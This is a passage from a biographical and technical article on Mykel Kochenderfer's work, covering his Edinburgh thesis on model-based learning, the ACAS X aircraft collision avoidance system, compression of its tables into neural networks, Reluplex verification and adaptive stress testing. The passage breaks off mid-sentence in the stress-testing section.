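# Mykel Kochenderfer's career in collision avoidance, decision making and AI safety

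## Education at Stanford and Edinburgh

Mykel Kochenderfer is a computer scientist and an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University. His early work on midair collisions led to ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and recommend a maneuver. He now also works on the safety of artificial intelligence, a field with far less settled practice than aviation for deciding when a machine is fit to act on its own. He is applying to AI the principles that made flying one of the safest ways to travel, according to Stanford FSI's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026), which announces a post he takes up in January 2027.

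According to Stanford University, Kochenderfer received both his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science there in 2003. His mentor at Stanford was Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of automated planning who had helped build the planner for Shakey, the first robot that could reason about its own actions. Kochenderfer was already looking for ways to produce good behavior without writing it by hand, and in 2003 he used genetic programming, a search method that imitates biological evolution, to evolve rules for stacking blocks.

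Kochenderfer recalled in a 2016 University of Edinburgh interview, *Mykel Kochenderfer*, that he had wanted to do a doctorate abroad and Nilsson had suggested Edinburgh. He joined the university's Institute of Perception, Action and Behaviour and finished in 2006. Gillian Hayes was his primary adviser, and John Levine and Austin Tate also advised him. In the acknowledgements to his thesis, *Adaptive Modelling and Planning for Learning Intelligent Behaviour* (2006), he traced many of its core ideas to early discussions with Nilsson.

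Before joining MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Kochenderfer also did AI research at Rockwell Scientific, the Honda Research Institute and Microsoft Research, according to the MIT Operations Research Center's seminar biography *Mykel J. Kochenderfer* (2011). The Microsoft post was an internship in Cambridge after his doctorate.

### Decisions under uncertainty

The thesis builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a known probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward or cost R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

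Caring for a houseplant is a simple example of a Markov decision process. Each morning the soil is either moist or dry (the states), and the owner either waters the plant or leaves it alone (the actions). If the owner waters it, the soil is always moist the next morning. Without water, moist soil dries out overnight with probability 0.3, and dry soil stays dry. The owner earns 1 point for each morning the soil is moist and none when it is dry, and loses half a point for each watering.

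A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy earns the most reward in the long run, with later rewards counting for a little less, say by a factor γ = 0.9 per day. Under that policy the value of a state, V(s), satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Dynamic programming solves this equation by working backwards from outcomes to choices. For the plant, it gives a value of about 6.8 for moist soil and 5.6 for dry soil. Watering moist soil would yield only 6.6, and leaving dry soil unwatered only 5.1, so the owner should water only when the soil is dry.

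Now suppose the owner cannot feel the soil and sees only the leaves, which droop on 80% of dry mornings and 10% of moist ones. The problem is now a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision maker sees only noisy evidence of the true state. The owner can keep a probability for each state and update it. If the soil was moist yesterday and got no water, the chance that it is dry today is 30%. Drooping leaves raise that to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. A policy must now assign an action to every possible probability instead of just two states, which makes POMDPs far harder to solve.

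Both versions assume the probabilities are known. The owner of an unfamiliar plant has to estimate them, and model-based reinforcement learning does this by learning a model of the world from experience, then using it to plan. If the owner records that moist soil dried out after 6 of 20 nights without water, the estimate is 6/20, or 0.3, and the planning goes ahead as before. Model-free methods estimate directly how much reward each action tends to bring in each state, without learning a model.

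Kochenderfer chose the model-based approach because it needs less experience. A model-free learner adjusts its estimates only along the paths it has taken, and it must start again if the goal changes. If the price of water doubles, the owner with a diary keeps the diary and recomputes only the plan.

### AMPS

Counting works for two states, but some problems have too many states for a learner to visit them all. Taxi World, one of the thesis's test problems, puts a taxi, a passenger and a destination on a 20-by-20 grid, which allows 64 million arrangements even ignoring whether the passenger is in the taxi. The usual remedy is abstraction, which groups similar states into regions and treats each region as a single state.

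Adaptive methods for doing this had existed since the early 1990s, and Kochenderfer found the same faults in most of them. They could make regions finer but never coarser, so an early mistake stayed in the model for good. They needed a large amount of data before changing anything. They grouped states but not actions, which doesn't help a robot that can move in any direction. Most were also slow because they compared every possible way of dividing a region before choosing one. Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had proposed both "splitting" and "lumping" regions in 1968, but they did not implement the idea.

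Kochenderfer's answer was the Adaptive Modelling and Planning System (AMPS), which he had outlined a year before the thesis in a two-page conference paper, *Adaptive Modeling and Planning for Reactive Agents* (Kochenderfer, 2005). AMPS starts with the crudest possible model, in which all states form one region, and then repeats a cycle.

AMPS begins by recording experience. Each record holds the state, the action, how long the action lasted, the reward, and whether the action failed or ended the task. AMPS keeps these records after using them because it must sort them again whenever the regions change.

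A "map" then assigns each recorded state to a region. The map can be a decision graph, a chain of tests such as "is the passenger north of the taxi?", or it can assign states by their distance to stored examples. Each region has its own grouping of actions, so directions can be grouped finely near a wall and very coarsely in open space.

AMPS estimates a model over these regions by counting, much as the plant owner does. Crossing a region takes a variable amount of time, so the model is a semi-Markov decision process, an MDP that also tracks durations. A learner often abandons an action partway through, and earlier methods either ignored the unfinished attempt or counted it as finished. Kochenderfer borrowed a technique from reliability engineering, where tests often end before the part breaks. If a taxi completes four crossings in 20 seconds and abandons a fifth after 5 seconds, the estimated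 rate is 4/25 per second, not 4/20. This correction assumes that durations are exponentially distributed.

AMPS then plans with dynamic programming, computing a value and a best action for each region. It uses a priority queue to first update the regions where a change matters most. It then usually takes the best action, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

Last, AMPS revises the map, again in order of priority. Two kinds of evidence call for a split:

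- The best action in a region sometimes leads somewhere valuable and sometimes somewhere poor. AMPS separates the journeys with above-average value from the rest. The larger the variance, the higher the priority.
- The best action sometimes gets stuck, for instance against a wall. AMPS separates the failures from the successes.

In either case, AMPS has two groups of examples and then needs a simple test that tells them apart. Finding that test is ordinary supervised learning, except that AMPS has produced the labels itself. This saves computation because AMPS selects which examples to separate before it searches for a way to separate them.

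AMPS merges regions to undo splits that later experience makes unnecessary. It joins two regions that share a best action if one leads to the other or both lead to the same third region. These rules resemble an unpublished Stanford algorithm, described by Nilsson, for simplifying plans. Because AMPS can merge regions later, it can split them early on little evidence.

### The Taxi World test

In Taxi World, a taxi can move in four directions, pick up a passenger and drop the passenger off. Each move has a 10% chance of going sideways instead of in the intended direction. The taxi is rewarded only for delivering the passenger, which almost never happens when it acts at random, so Kochenderfer gave AMPS three training episodes with a teacher who deliberately acted at random 10% of the time. AMPS then ran without the teacher for 100 episodes of at most 500 steps each.

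In one sample run, AMPS first tried to drop off a passenger who was not in the taxi. The action failed, and the map split. AMPS then drove left into the wall, and the map split again. By the time the taxi reached the passenger, the map had seven regions, and AMPS made the delivery. In the sixth episode, AMPS moved back and forth between two regions until time ran out, because one region grouped positions that needed different moves. AMPS completed 88 of the run's 100 episodes.

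For the comparison with other methods Kochenderfer averaged over 100 runs. The ranges below are 99% confidence intervals.

| Method | Regions | Deliveries in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| AMPS | learned and revised | 82.45 ± 2.65 |
| Prioritized sweeping (model-based) | fixed in advance | 67.96 ± 3.30 |
| Q(λ) (model-free) | fixed in advance | 45.93 ± 3.50 |
| Sarsa(λ) (model-free) | fixed in advance | 43.83 ± 3.67 |
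| Behavioral cloning (imitates the teacher) | learned from the teacher, then frozen | 36.62 ± 5.55 |
| Random actions | none | 0.30 ± 0.12 |
| Q(λ) or Sarsa(λ) | none | 0.27 ± 0.12 |

Without regions, the model-free methods did no better than chance. With the same fixed regions, the model-based method solved about 50% more problems than the model-free ones, which is fairly direct evidence that learning a model helps. The further gap between prioritized sweeping and AMPS is harder to interpret, because the fixed regions were the finest that AMPS's tests could produce, and a coarser set might have suited the older methods better. Kochenderfer's other main test, Corner World, in which a robot rounds a bend in a track, showed how much region size can matter. Q(λ) reached 90% success only with grid cells between 1/16 and 1/8 of a meter wide, while prioritized sweeping reached it with cells from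 1/16 of a meter to 2 meters wide.

AMPS also beat UTree and TTree, the two earlier methods most like it, over ten episodes of Taxi World. TTree came close once Kochenderfer gave it the same ability to detect failure, but it needed around 35 times the computation. However, he used his own versions of the two algorithms, with some changes from the originals, and TTree's inventor had not designed it for learning by interaction.

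He also switched off parts of AMPS to see what each contributed. The full system averaged 6.20 deliveries over ten episodes. It averaged 1.46 when it split regions using only the failure test, and 0.05 using only the value test, because a model with a single region has no differences in value to act on. Extra planning updates at each step helped little as long as AMPS updated the region it had just visited, and Kochenderfer concluded that the main challenge for methods of this kind "is modelling, not planning."

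He acknowledged that AMPS is not always the right choice. Someone who already has good regions may do better with prioritized sweeping alone. Model-free methods can do just as well where experience is freely available, and another approach may be appropriate where a simulator of the problem exists. AMPS suits a learner with little prior knowledge and modest computing power, for whom experience is hard to obtain. He had tested it on relatively few problems, all small simulations, and left open how well it would scale.

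The thesis also assumes that the learner observes the true state of the world. Kochenderfer considered large partially observable problems generally infeasible to solve. As further work, he proposed letting AMPS base distinctions on past observations as well as the present one, but warned that even a relatively simple scheme could be slow and prone to finding patterns in noise.

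## Aircraft collision avoidance at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

After his doctorate, Kochenderfer worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center in Massachusetts, until 2013. His research there focused mainly on midair collisions, which no system can learn to avoid by trial and error. He kept the model-based method of his thesis, but the data now came from air traffic radar, and a computer on the ground completed the planning long before takeoff.

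Lincoln had worked on aircraft collision avoidance for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since the 1970s. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, which together killed 226 people, convinced Congress that airliners needed a backup that didn't depend on air traffic control or pilots' eyesight. The result was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must now carry.

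### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then applies a long list of rules. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes these rules in detail.

TCAS first tests whether another aircraft is a threat. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed, so two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are 30 seconds apart. It also projects both altitudes forward in straight lines. TCAS treats the other aircraft as a threat if the time and the projected vertical gap are both below set thresholds.

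TCAS then calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. It generally picks the direction that gives more separation, with a strong bias against crossing the other aircraft's altitude. Last, it looks for the mildest instruction that still gives enough room, such as "do not climb" instead of "descend", and issues it as the resolution advisory. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the units exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

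All of this depends on one prediction of what the pilot will do. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm, also at Lincoln, compared TCAS's prediction with recordings from the Boston area in 2005 and early 2006. Only 13% of pilots' responses were as quick and vigorous as predicted. In 63%, the pilot maneuvered in the right direction but more slowly or gently. In the other 24%, the pilot maneuvered in the opposite direction, in some cases probably because the other aircraft was in sight and the maneuver TCAS advised seemed unnecessary.

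On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS instructed the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend, but an air traffic controller told the Tu-154 crew to descend. They followed the controller while the 757 crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. The accident killed 71 people, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. A system that detected that the Tu-154 crew was not complying could have told the 757 to climb instead, but TCAS's rules did not allow that reversal.

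Engineers later added a rule for that situation. But each repair made the next one harder, and a fix to one part of the threat test had already caused unexpected effects elsewhere. Some rules were so old that nobody could say why they existed. TCAS also raised too many false alarms. In some situations, more than 80% of its alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision, and the FAA was planning to let aircraft fly closer together.

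### Encounter models

Anyone who wants to replace TCAS has to show that the replacement prevents collisions, but collisions are very rare in real traffic. Safety engineers therefore count near midair collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Even these are so rare that radar recordings don't give a good estimate of their frequency.

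An encounter model avoids this problem by generating realistic close encounters between aircraft. Kochenderfer built one for US airspace with Matthew Edwards, Leo Espindle, Kuchar and Daniel Griffith, using nine months of national radar data from more than 120 sensors. They used actual encounters to estimate how likely an aircraft is to turn, climb or change speed, given what it is already doing. Engineers can then generate as many new encounters as they want and simulate each one with and without a collision avoidance system.

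Near misses are rare even among these close encounters. In the 2010 simulations, about 1 in 321 encounters ended in a near midair collision without a collision avoidance system, and about 1 in 5,800 did with TCAS. Half a million ordinary samples would contain fewer than 90 near midair collisions with TCAS, so Kochenderfer and colleagues used importance sampling, which generates dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then reduces the weight of each one by the same factor.

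The risk ratio is the probability of a near midair collision when aircraft use a collision avoidance system, divided by the probability when they don't. TCAS, the benchmark for any successor, had a risk ratio of 0.0554, so it removed about 94% of the risk.

### The 2010 proposal

Kochenderfer wrote the 2010 report with James Chryssanthacopoulos of Lincoln and two MIT professors, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez. They proposed that instead of writing the rules, engineers build models of how aircraft move, how pilots respond and how sensors err, and agree on penalties for a collision and for an alert. A computer would then treat the encounter as a Markov decision process and find the advice with the lowest expected penalty. They argued that this would take less labor and be easier to trust, because engineers can check a model of pilot behavior against recordings, which is much harder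 to do with a rule, and can update the model and run the optimization again when the airspace changes.

Their first attempt was less safe than TCAS. In 500,000 simulated encounters its risk ratio was 0.136, more than twice that of TCAS, although it alerted in only 13.1% of encounters, compared with 51.1% for TCAS. They had kept the model simple to demonstrate the idea. It covered only vertical motion, treated sensor readings as exact and could not change an advisory after issuing it. In one simulated encounter it issued an advisory to descend beneath a climbing aircraft, which then leveled off in the way. TCAS also began with a descent advisory but strengthened it in time. A lower penalty for alerting would have made the new logic safer but produced more alerts, and they left that change for later work.

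### ACAS X

The FAA formed a team of several organizations to develop the idea, which became the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its advice comes from a large table of numbers, which a computer fills in by dynamic programming, working backward from the moment of a possible collision.

The following step uses illustrative numbers. A collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10.

| If the pilot climbs, collision risk falls | Expected cost of no alert | Expected cost of a climb advisory |
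|---|---|---|
| from 5% to 1% | 50 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| from 0.5% to 0.1% | 5 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

In the first state the best choice is to alert, which gives the state a cost of 20. In the second it is to wait, which gives a cost of 5. The computer then moves back one second. Suppose an aircraft has an even chance of reaching either state. If the system waits, the expected cost is the average of 20 and 5, or 12.5. If it alerts at once and the climb leaves the same risks of 1% and 0.1%, the expected cost is 10 plus an average of 5.5, or 15.5. Waiting is better because the alert may prove unnecessary.

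ACAS X shows the same behavior, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it may briefly delay an alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher. The delay avoids some alerts altogether and makes the system less likely to advise the wrong direction and have to reverse it.

The real problem needs as many as 10 million states, describing the positions and velocities of the aircraft. In 2012 an ordinary desktop computer took about 10 minutes to solve it, and the resulting table took up about 300 MB. There are more possible flight paths than particles in the universe, but dynamic programming doesn't have to list them. The pilot model also changed to give some probability to a wide range of delays, so the table already allows for pilots who react late.

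In flight, ACAS X repeats the same steps once a second:

1. Its sensors measure the position of the other aircraft.
2. It combines the new measurements with its earlier estimate to work out how likely each possible state is.
3. It looks up the cost of every advisory in each of those states.
4. It averages the costs, giving more weight to likelier states, and chooses the advisory with the lowest average.
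5. The pilot hears the advisory and sees the required rate of climb or descent, or hears nothing if the best choice is not to alert.

If the system assigns a probability of 60% to the first state in the table above and 40% to the second, a climb advisory has an average cost of 16.4 and no alert has an average cost of 32, so the system issues the climb advisory. This is a practical way to avoid the difficulty of solving large partially observable problems, which Kochenderfer had noted in his thesis. The computer solves the easier problem, in which the state is known, and ACAS X accounts for uncertainty only when it reads the table.

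### Results

Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that, by 2012, the new logic produced 47% less collision risk and 40% fewer alerts than TCAS in simulation. ACAS X alerted 56% less often when aircraft passed each other with an intentional 500 feet of vertical separation, a situation that accounted for about half of recorded US advisories. In one such encounter, TCAS issued an advisory to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, reversed it to a climb two seconds later and then issued an advisory to level off. ACAS X issued only a "do not descend" advisory, and the pilot probably did not intend to descend.

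The paper also mistakenly states that the risk ratio shows a 54% improvement in safety. The ratio is 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a fall of about 46%. The 54% is the share of the risk that remains.

ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS. The optimization accounted only for modeled traffic, and the team had not explicitly modeled these approaches because the aircraft fly close together but are rarely in danger. The team had also tuned the logic over six rounds against its test encounters, so the favorable results partly reflect how well it fitted those encounters.

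MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) reports that the FAA flew an ACAS X prototype through more than 120 encounter scenarios in 2013. It also gives later figures of 59% less collision risk and 25% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. The Air Current reports 20% less risk and 65% fewer nuisance alerts for airplanes. The figures do not measure quite the same things, but all show ACAS X improving on TCAS in both safety and alerts.

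### Certifying a table

Engineers can read the rules of TCAS with effort, but a table of millions of numbers gives little idea of why the system made a decision. In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues raised this as a concern for certification. One option was to use the optimized logic only as a guide for engineers, who would still write the rules by hand. That would have kept the familiar certification process but given up some performance and taken longer.

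The other way was to put the table itself on the aircraft, as ACAS X does. The authors argued that regulators could then examine how the engineers had produced the table, because they could understand its purpose from the models and costs even where they could not from the individual numbers. Plots of the best action in different situations would make its behavior easier to inspect. The table would still have to pass tests in millions of simulated encounters and in flight.

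Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table by mathematical proof. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, with FAA funding and in close collaboration with the ACAS X team. For each advisory they worked out a "safe region," a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near midair collision. They proved these regions correct with a computer theorem prover, then compared them with the advice at every point in the table. ACAS X combines one table for horizontal motion with another for vertical motion, so they had about 648.6 billion combinations to check.

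Assuming the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, 97.7% of the points were either safe or could not have been made safe by any advisory. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been safer. In one case, an aircraft was about to climb safely past another when ACAS X advised it not to climb, which put the two on course for a near midair collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, and the developers were correcting it when the paper appeared.

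The 2.3% is a share of the points in a table, not a failure rate, and rare combinations of speeds count as much as common ones. The proof also assumes that each advisory stays in force forever, whereas ACAS X can revise its advice a second later and would have corrected itself in many of these cases. On the other hand, the proof assumes perfect sensors, straight flight paths and another aircraft with no collision avoidance system, and Jeannin and colleagues did not check the values that ACAS X interpolates between the points. Even so, they found a real flaw that the developers could fix before the system entered service.

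### The team

Kochenderfer was the technical lead for developing the algorithm, according to the MIT Operations Research Center. Neal Suchy, who ran the TCAS program at the FAA, saw the new logic's potential early and set up a program to pursue it. Wes Olson managed the work at Lincoln, with oversight from Gregg Shoults, and contributed to the concept and the performance analysis. Jessica Holland, a commercial pilot, assessed how TCAS performed and worked on its successor. Chryssanthacopoulos developed and tested algorithms, and several of the main ideas came from the collaboration with Kaelbling, Lozano-Pérez and Selim Temizer at MIT.

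MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave Kochenderfer one of its two 2011 Early Career Technical Achievement Awards for his work on the new collision avoidance system and on advanced air traffic control techniques. Kuchar presented the award.

### Standards and use

In February 2020, an FAA order approved ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large airplanes, as a standard. The order also covers ACAS Xo, which is for special operations such as the parallel approaches that had caused trouble in 2012. In March 2022, the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS equipment. But Maggard (2023), in the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems*, noted that no manufacturer had applied to certify a product under the new order. In March 2026, the FAA had still not certified a commercial product, according to The Air Current.

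Switching from TCAS to ACAS Xa should not be hard for airlines, because both run on the same components. Aerospace America describes the switch as a software upgrade. But airlines don't have to make it. US rules accept either system, and European law has done so since March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported.

The other versions are at different stages:

- **ACAS Xu** is for large unmanned aircraft, and Kochenderfer's Stanford group later compressed its tables into neural networks. In a 2014 test an unmanned aircraft made a coordinated avoidance maneuver automatically for the first time. The FAA cleared the way for certifying Xu equipment in early 2026. Unmanned Airspace reports that its new orders, effective 26 February, include radar functions designed to support Xu.
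- **ACAS sXu** is for small drones. Hague, in *Preventing Mid-Air Collisions Earns Drone Team Prestigious Award*, says that the design standard was complete in late 2022 but that the FAA was still working out policy for manufacturers.
- **ACAS Xr** is for helicopters and can recommend turns as well as climbs and descents. NASA finished a series of flight tests in October 2023, which Rorie and Smith (2024), in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, describe. As of March 2026 the industry expected to complete the standard later that year.

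Pressure to adopt ACAS X grew after 29 January 2025, when an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, D.C. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system. TCAS on the jet warned of nearby traffic about 19 seconds before impact but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it does not issue those instructions below 1,000 feet and the aircraft were at about 300 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that ACAS X would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before impact. It recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on every aircraft that now carries TCAS, and on helicopters in the busiest airspace. But ACAS Xa has the same 1,000-foot limit as TCAS, so installing it on the jet would not by itself have produced an instruction. The NTSB also wants the FAA to study lowering that limit.

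Congress has concentrated on ADS-B In, a more basic technology that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. ACAS X needs ADS-B In, but ADS-B In alone does not give pilots instructions for avoiding a collision. In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the one on requiring ADS-B In (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). On 7 December congressional leaders announced a compromise bill that would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash*). The requirement would cover civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, except on high-security missions (Associated Press, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*).

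## The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and the textbooks

In 2013 Kochenderfer became an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford and stayed on at Lincoln as a consultant. He directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), which develops ways of making good decisions in uncertain, changing conditions, mainly for air traffic control, unmanned aircraft and automated driving. According to the lab, its students come from aeronautics, computer science, mechanical engineering, and computational and mathematical engineering. Kochenderfer told the University of Edinburgh that his first three doctoral students graduated in June 2016.

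In 2017 he received a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, according to the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's *Mykel John Kochenderfer*. He was still an assistant professor in late 2018 but an associate professor by 2021.

Stanford University's list of Kochenderfer's publications includes work on wildfire surveillance, geothermal fields, mechanical ventilators and an exoskeleton that adapts to the person walking in it. His Stanford co-authors include Clark Barrett, who works on automated proof, Stephen Boyd, who works on optimization, and the roboticist Mac Schwager. Some of the laboratory's best-known work came directly from ACAS X and began with a data table that was too large to store on an aircraft.

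### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Its table for turns has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Dynamic programming produced a table of several hundred gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, which still left 120 million states. Each state has a score for each of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no alert. That makes 600 million numbers, or more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers are old, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted something under about 120 MB.

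Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the table with a neural network. Kyle Julian was a doctoral student at Stanford and Michael Owen worked at Lincoln. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. Such a node is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). This network takes the seven inputs and produces the five scores, and training adjusts the weights until the scores are close to those in the table. The aircraft then needs only the weights, about 600,000 numbers that take up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the space the table needed.

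In many states the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, so even a tiny error in the network's scores can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore changed the training penalty to count an error more heavily if it lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. The network then reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, up from 72–74% with an ordinary penalty.

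In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near midair collision was about 18% lower with the network than with the table. The network is a compressed copy of the table, but it can perform better because its scores change smoothly between stored states, where the table uses the scores of the nearest one.

The network was also 50 times slower, a serious drawback because ACAS Xu may have to deal with 30 other aircraft and finish its calculations within a second. Julian and colleagues divided the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one has to run for any given state. This solved the speed problem, but the first set of small networks had 25% more collision risk than the table, which the developers had updated in the meantime. One cause was an abrupt jump in the table's scores, which a smooth function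 fits badly. Another was that ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in flight, and the training had not included those adjustments. With both problems fixed, the networks did about as well as the table in 10 million simulated encounters.

| Measure | Updated table | 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Near midair collisions per 100,000 encounters | 14.72 | 14.51 |
| Probability of an alert | 67.05% | 65.13% |
| Probability of a reversed advisory | 2.70% | 3.14% |
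| Probability of an alert that stops and starts again | 9.69% | 8.01% |
| Computing time | 1 | 0.97 |

The difference in collision risk is only about 1%, so it is best treated as a tie. Julian and colleagues call the increase in reversals slight, although it is 16%.

### Reluplex

Nobody had put a neural network into certified, safety-critical avionics before, and simulation alone was unlikely to persuade a regulator. Jeannin and colleagues had been able to check the ACAS X table point by point, but a network also produces an output for every input between those points, so no finite list of checks can cover all of its inputs.

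Julian and Kochenderfer had presented a first version of the compression in 2016. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett, David Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer, all at Stanford, showed how to prove statements about an early set of the 45 networks.

Engineers might want to prove, for example, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input with an aircraft directly ahead for which "clear of conflict" gets the best score. If it can show that no such input exists, the property is proved.

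The ReLUs make this hard. Each one is either active and passes on its sum unchanged, or inactive and passes on zero. For a fixed choice of which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, can solve quickly. But each ACAS Xu network had 300 ReLUs, which allows 2³⁰⁰ choices, or about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex puts off these choices for as long as it can. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that violate the ReLU function.

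1. It starts with trial values for all the variables.
2. It corrects any value that lies outside its permitted range.
3. It picks a ReLU whose input and output disagree and changes one of them to match. This may push some other value out of range, in which case it goes back to step 2.
4. If it has had to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two, one part with the ReLU active and the other with it inactive.

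Reluplex keeps narrowing the ranges as it searches. If the input to a ReLU can only be positive, the ReLU must be active and needs no split. If the ranges contradict each other, that part of the search contains no counterexample. Often, Reluplex had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs because the ranges settled the rest.

A network with just two ReLUs is enough to see this. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

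$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

To check whether y can be 0.5 or more, Reluplex starts with every value at 0. It raises y to 0.5, then raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 so that the sum is correct. The input to that ReLU is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, as it should. All the constraints are satisfied, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting. The ranges alone prove that y can't be more than 1, because the first ReLU's output is at most 1 and the second's is always 0.

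Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Some applied to most of the 45 networks and some to only one.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
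| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region, such as a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 each | Proved for all |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
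| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | False |

The 35 failures were acceptable. The networks were strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the other aircraft was far away. The last failure in the table was a real error, in which the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already pointed to the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

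This was a large step forward, since earlier dedicated tools could handle only about 20 hidden nodes. On eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of five existing solvers solved three. Still, one of the ten properties took 50 hours to prove for a single network. The general problem is NP-complete, so any method of this kind will probably fail on some networks.

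Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, so it can't fully guarantee its results, although it monitors and corrects the accumulated error. A proof about a network's scores also doesn't show that an aircraft following the network's advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested proving this by combining their method with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues.

The 45 networks became a standard test for other researchers. *MUC-G4* (2025), which presents a way to re-verify networks after compression, uses them alongside networks that read digits from 784-pixel images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Kochenderfer and Barrett have also moved on to verifying a network together with the system it controls, in *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), written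 with Samuel Akinwande and Chelsea Sidrane. Nothing in this line of work is close to the scale of a large language model, which has billions of weights, compared with about 11,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

### Adaptive stress testing

Reluplex requires every weight in the network, but testers often have much less information. Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center, Kochenderfer and others helped validate ACAS X using prototypes that the FAA gave them as compiled software, whose inner workings they couldn't see. They could run the prototypes in a simulator, but ACAS X fails so rarely that ordinary random simulations might never show a failure.

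Kochenderfer and his colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, first published in 2015, to search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account. The aim is to find the most likely failure rather than just any failure, since a pilot who swerves violently enough at the last moment can hit almost anything.

They treat the search as an MDP, with the usual roles reversed. The decision maker is now an adversary trying to make ACAS X fail. The state s is the state of the simulator, and the action x is a disturbance, such as a turn or climb by one of the pilots. The reward is

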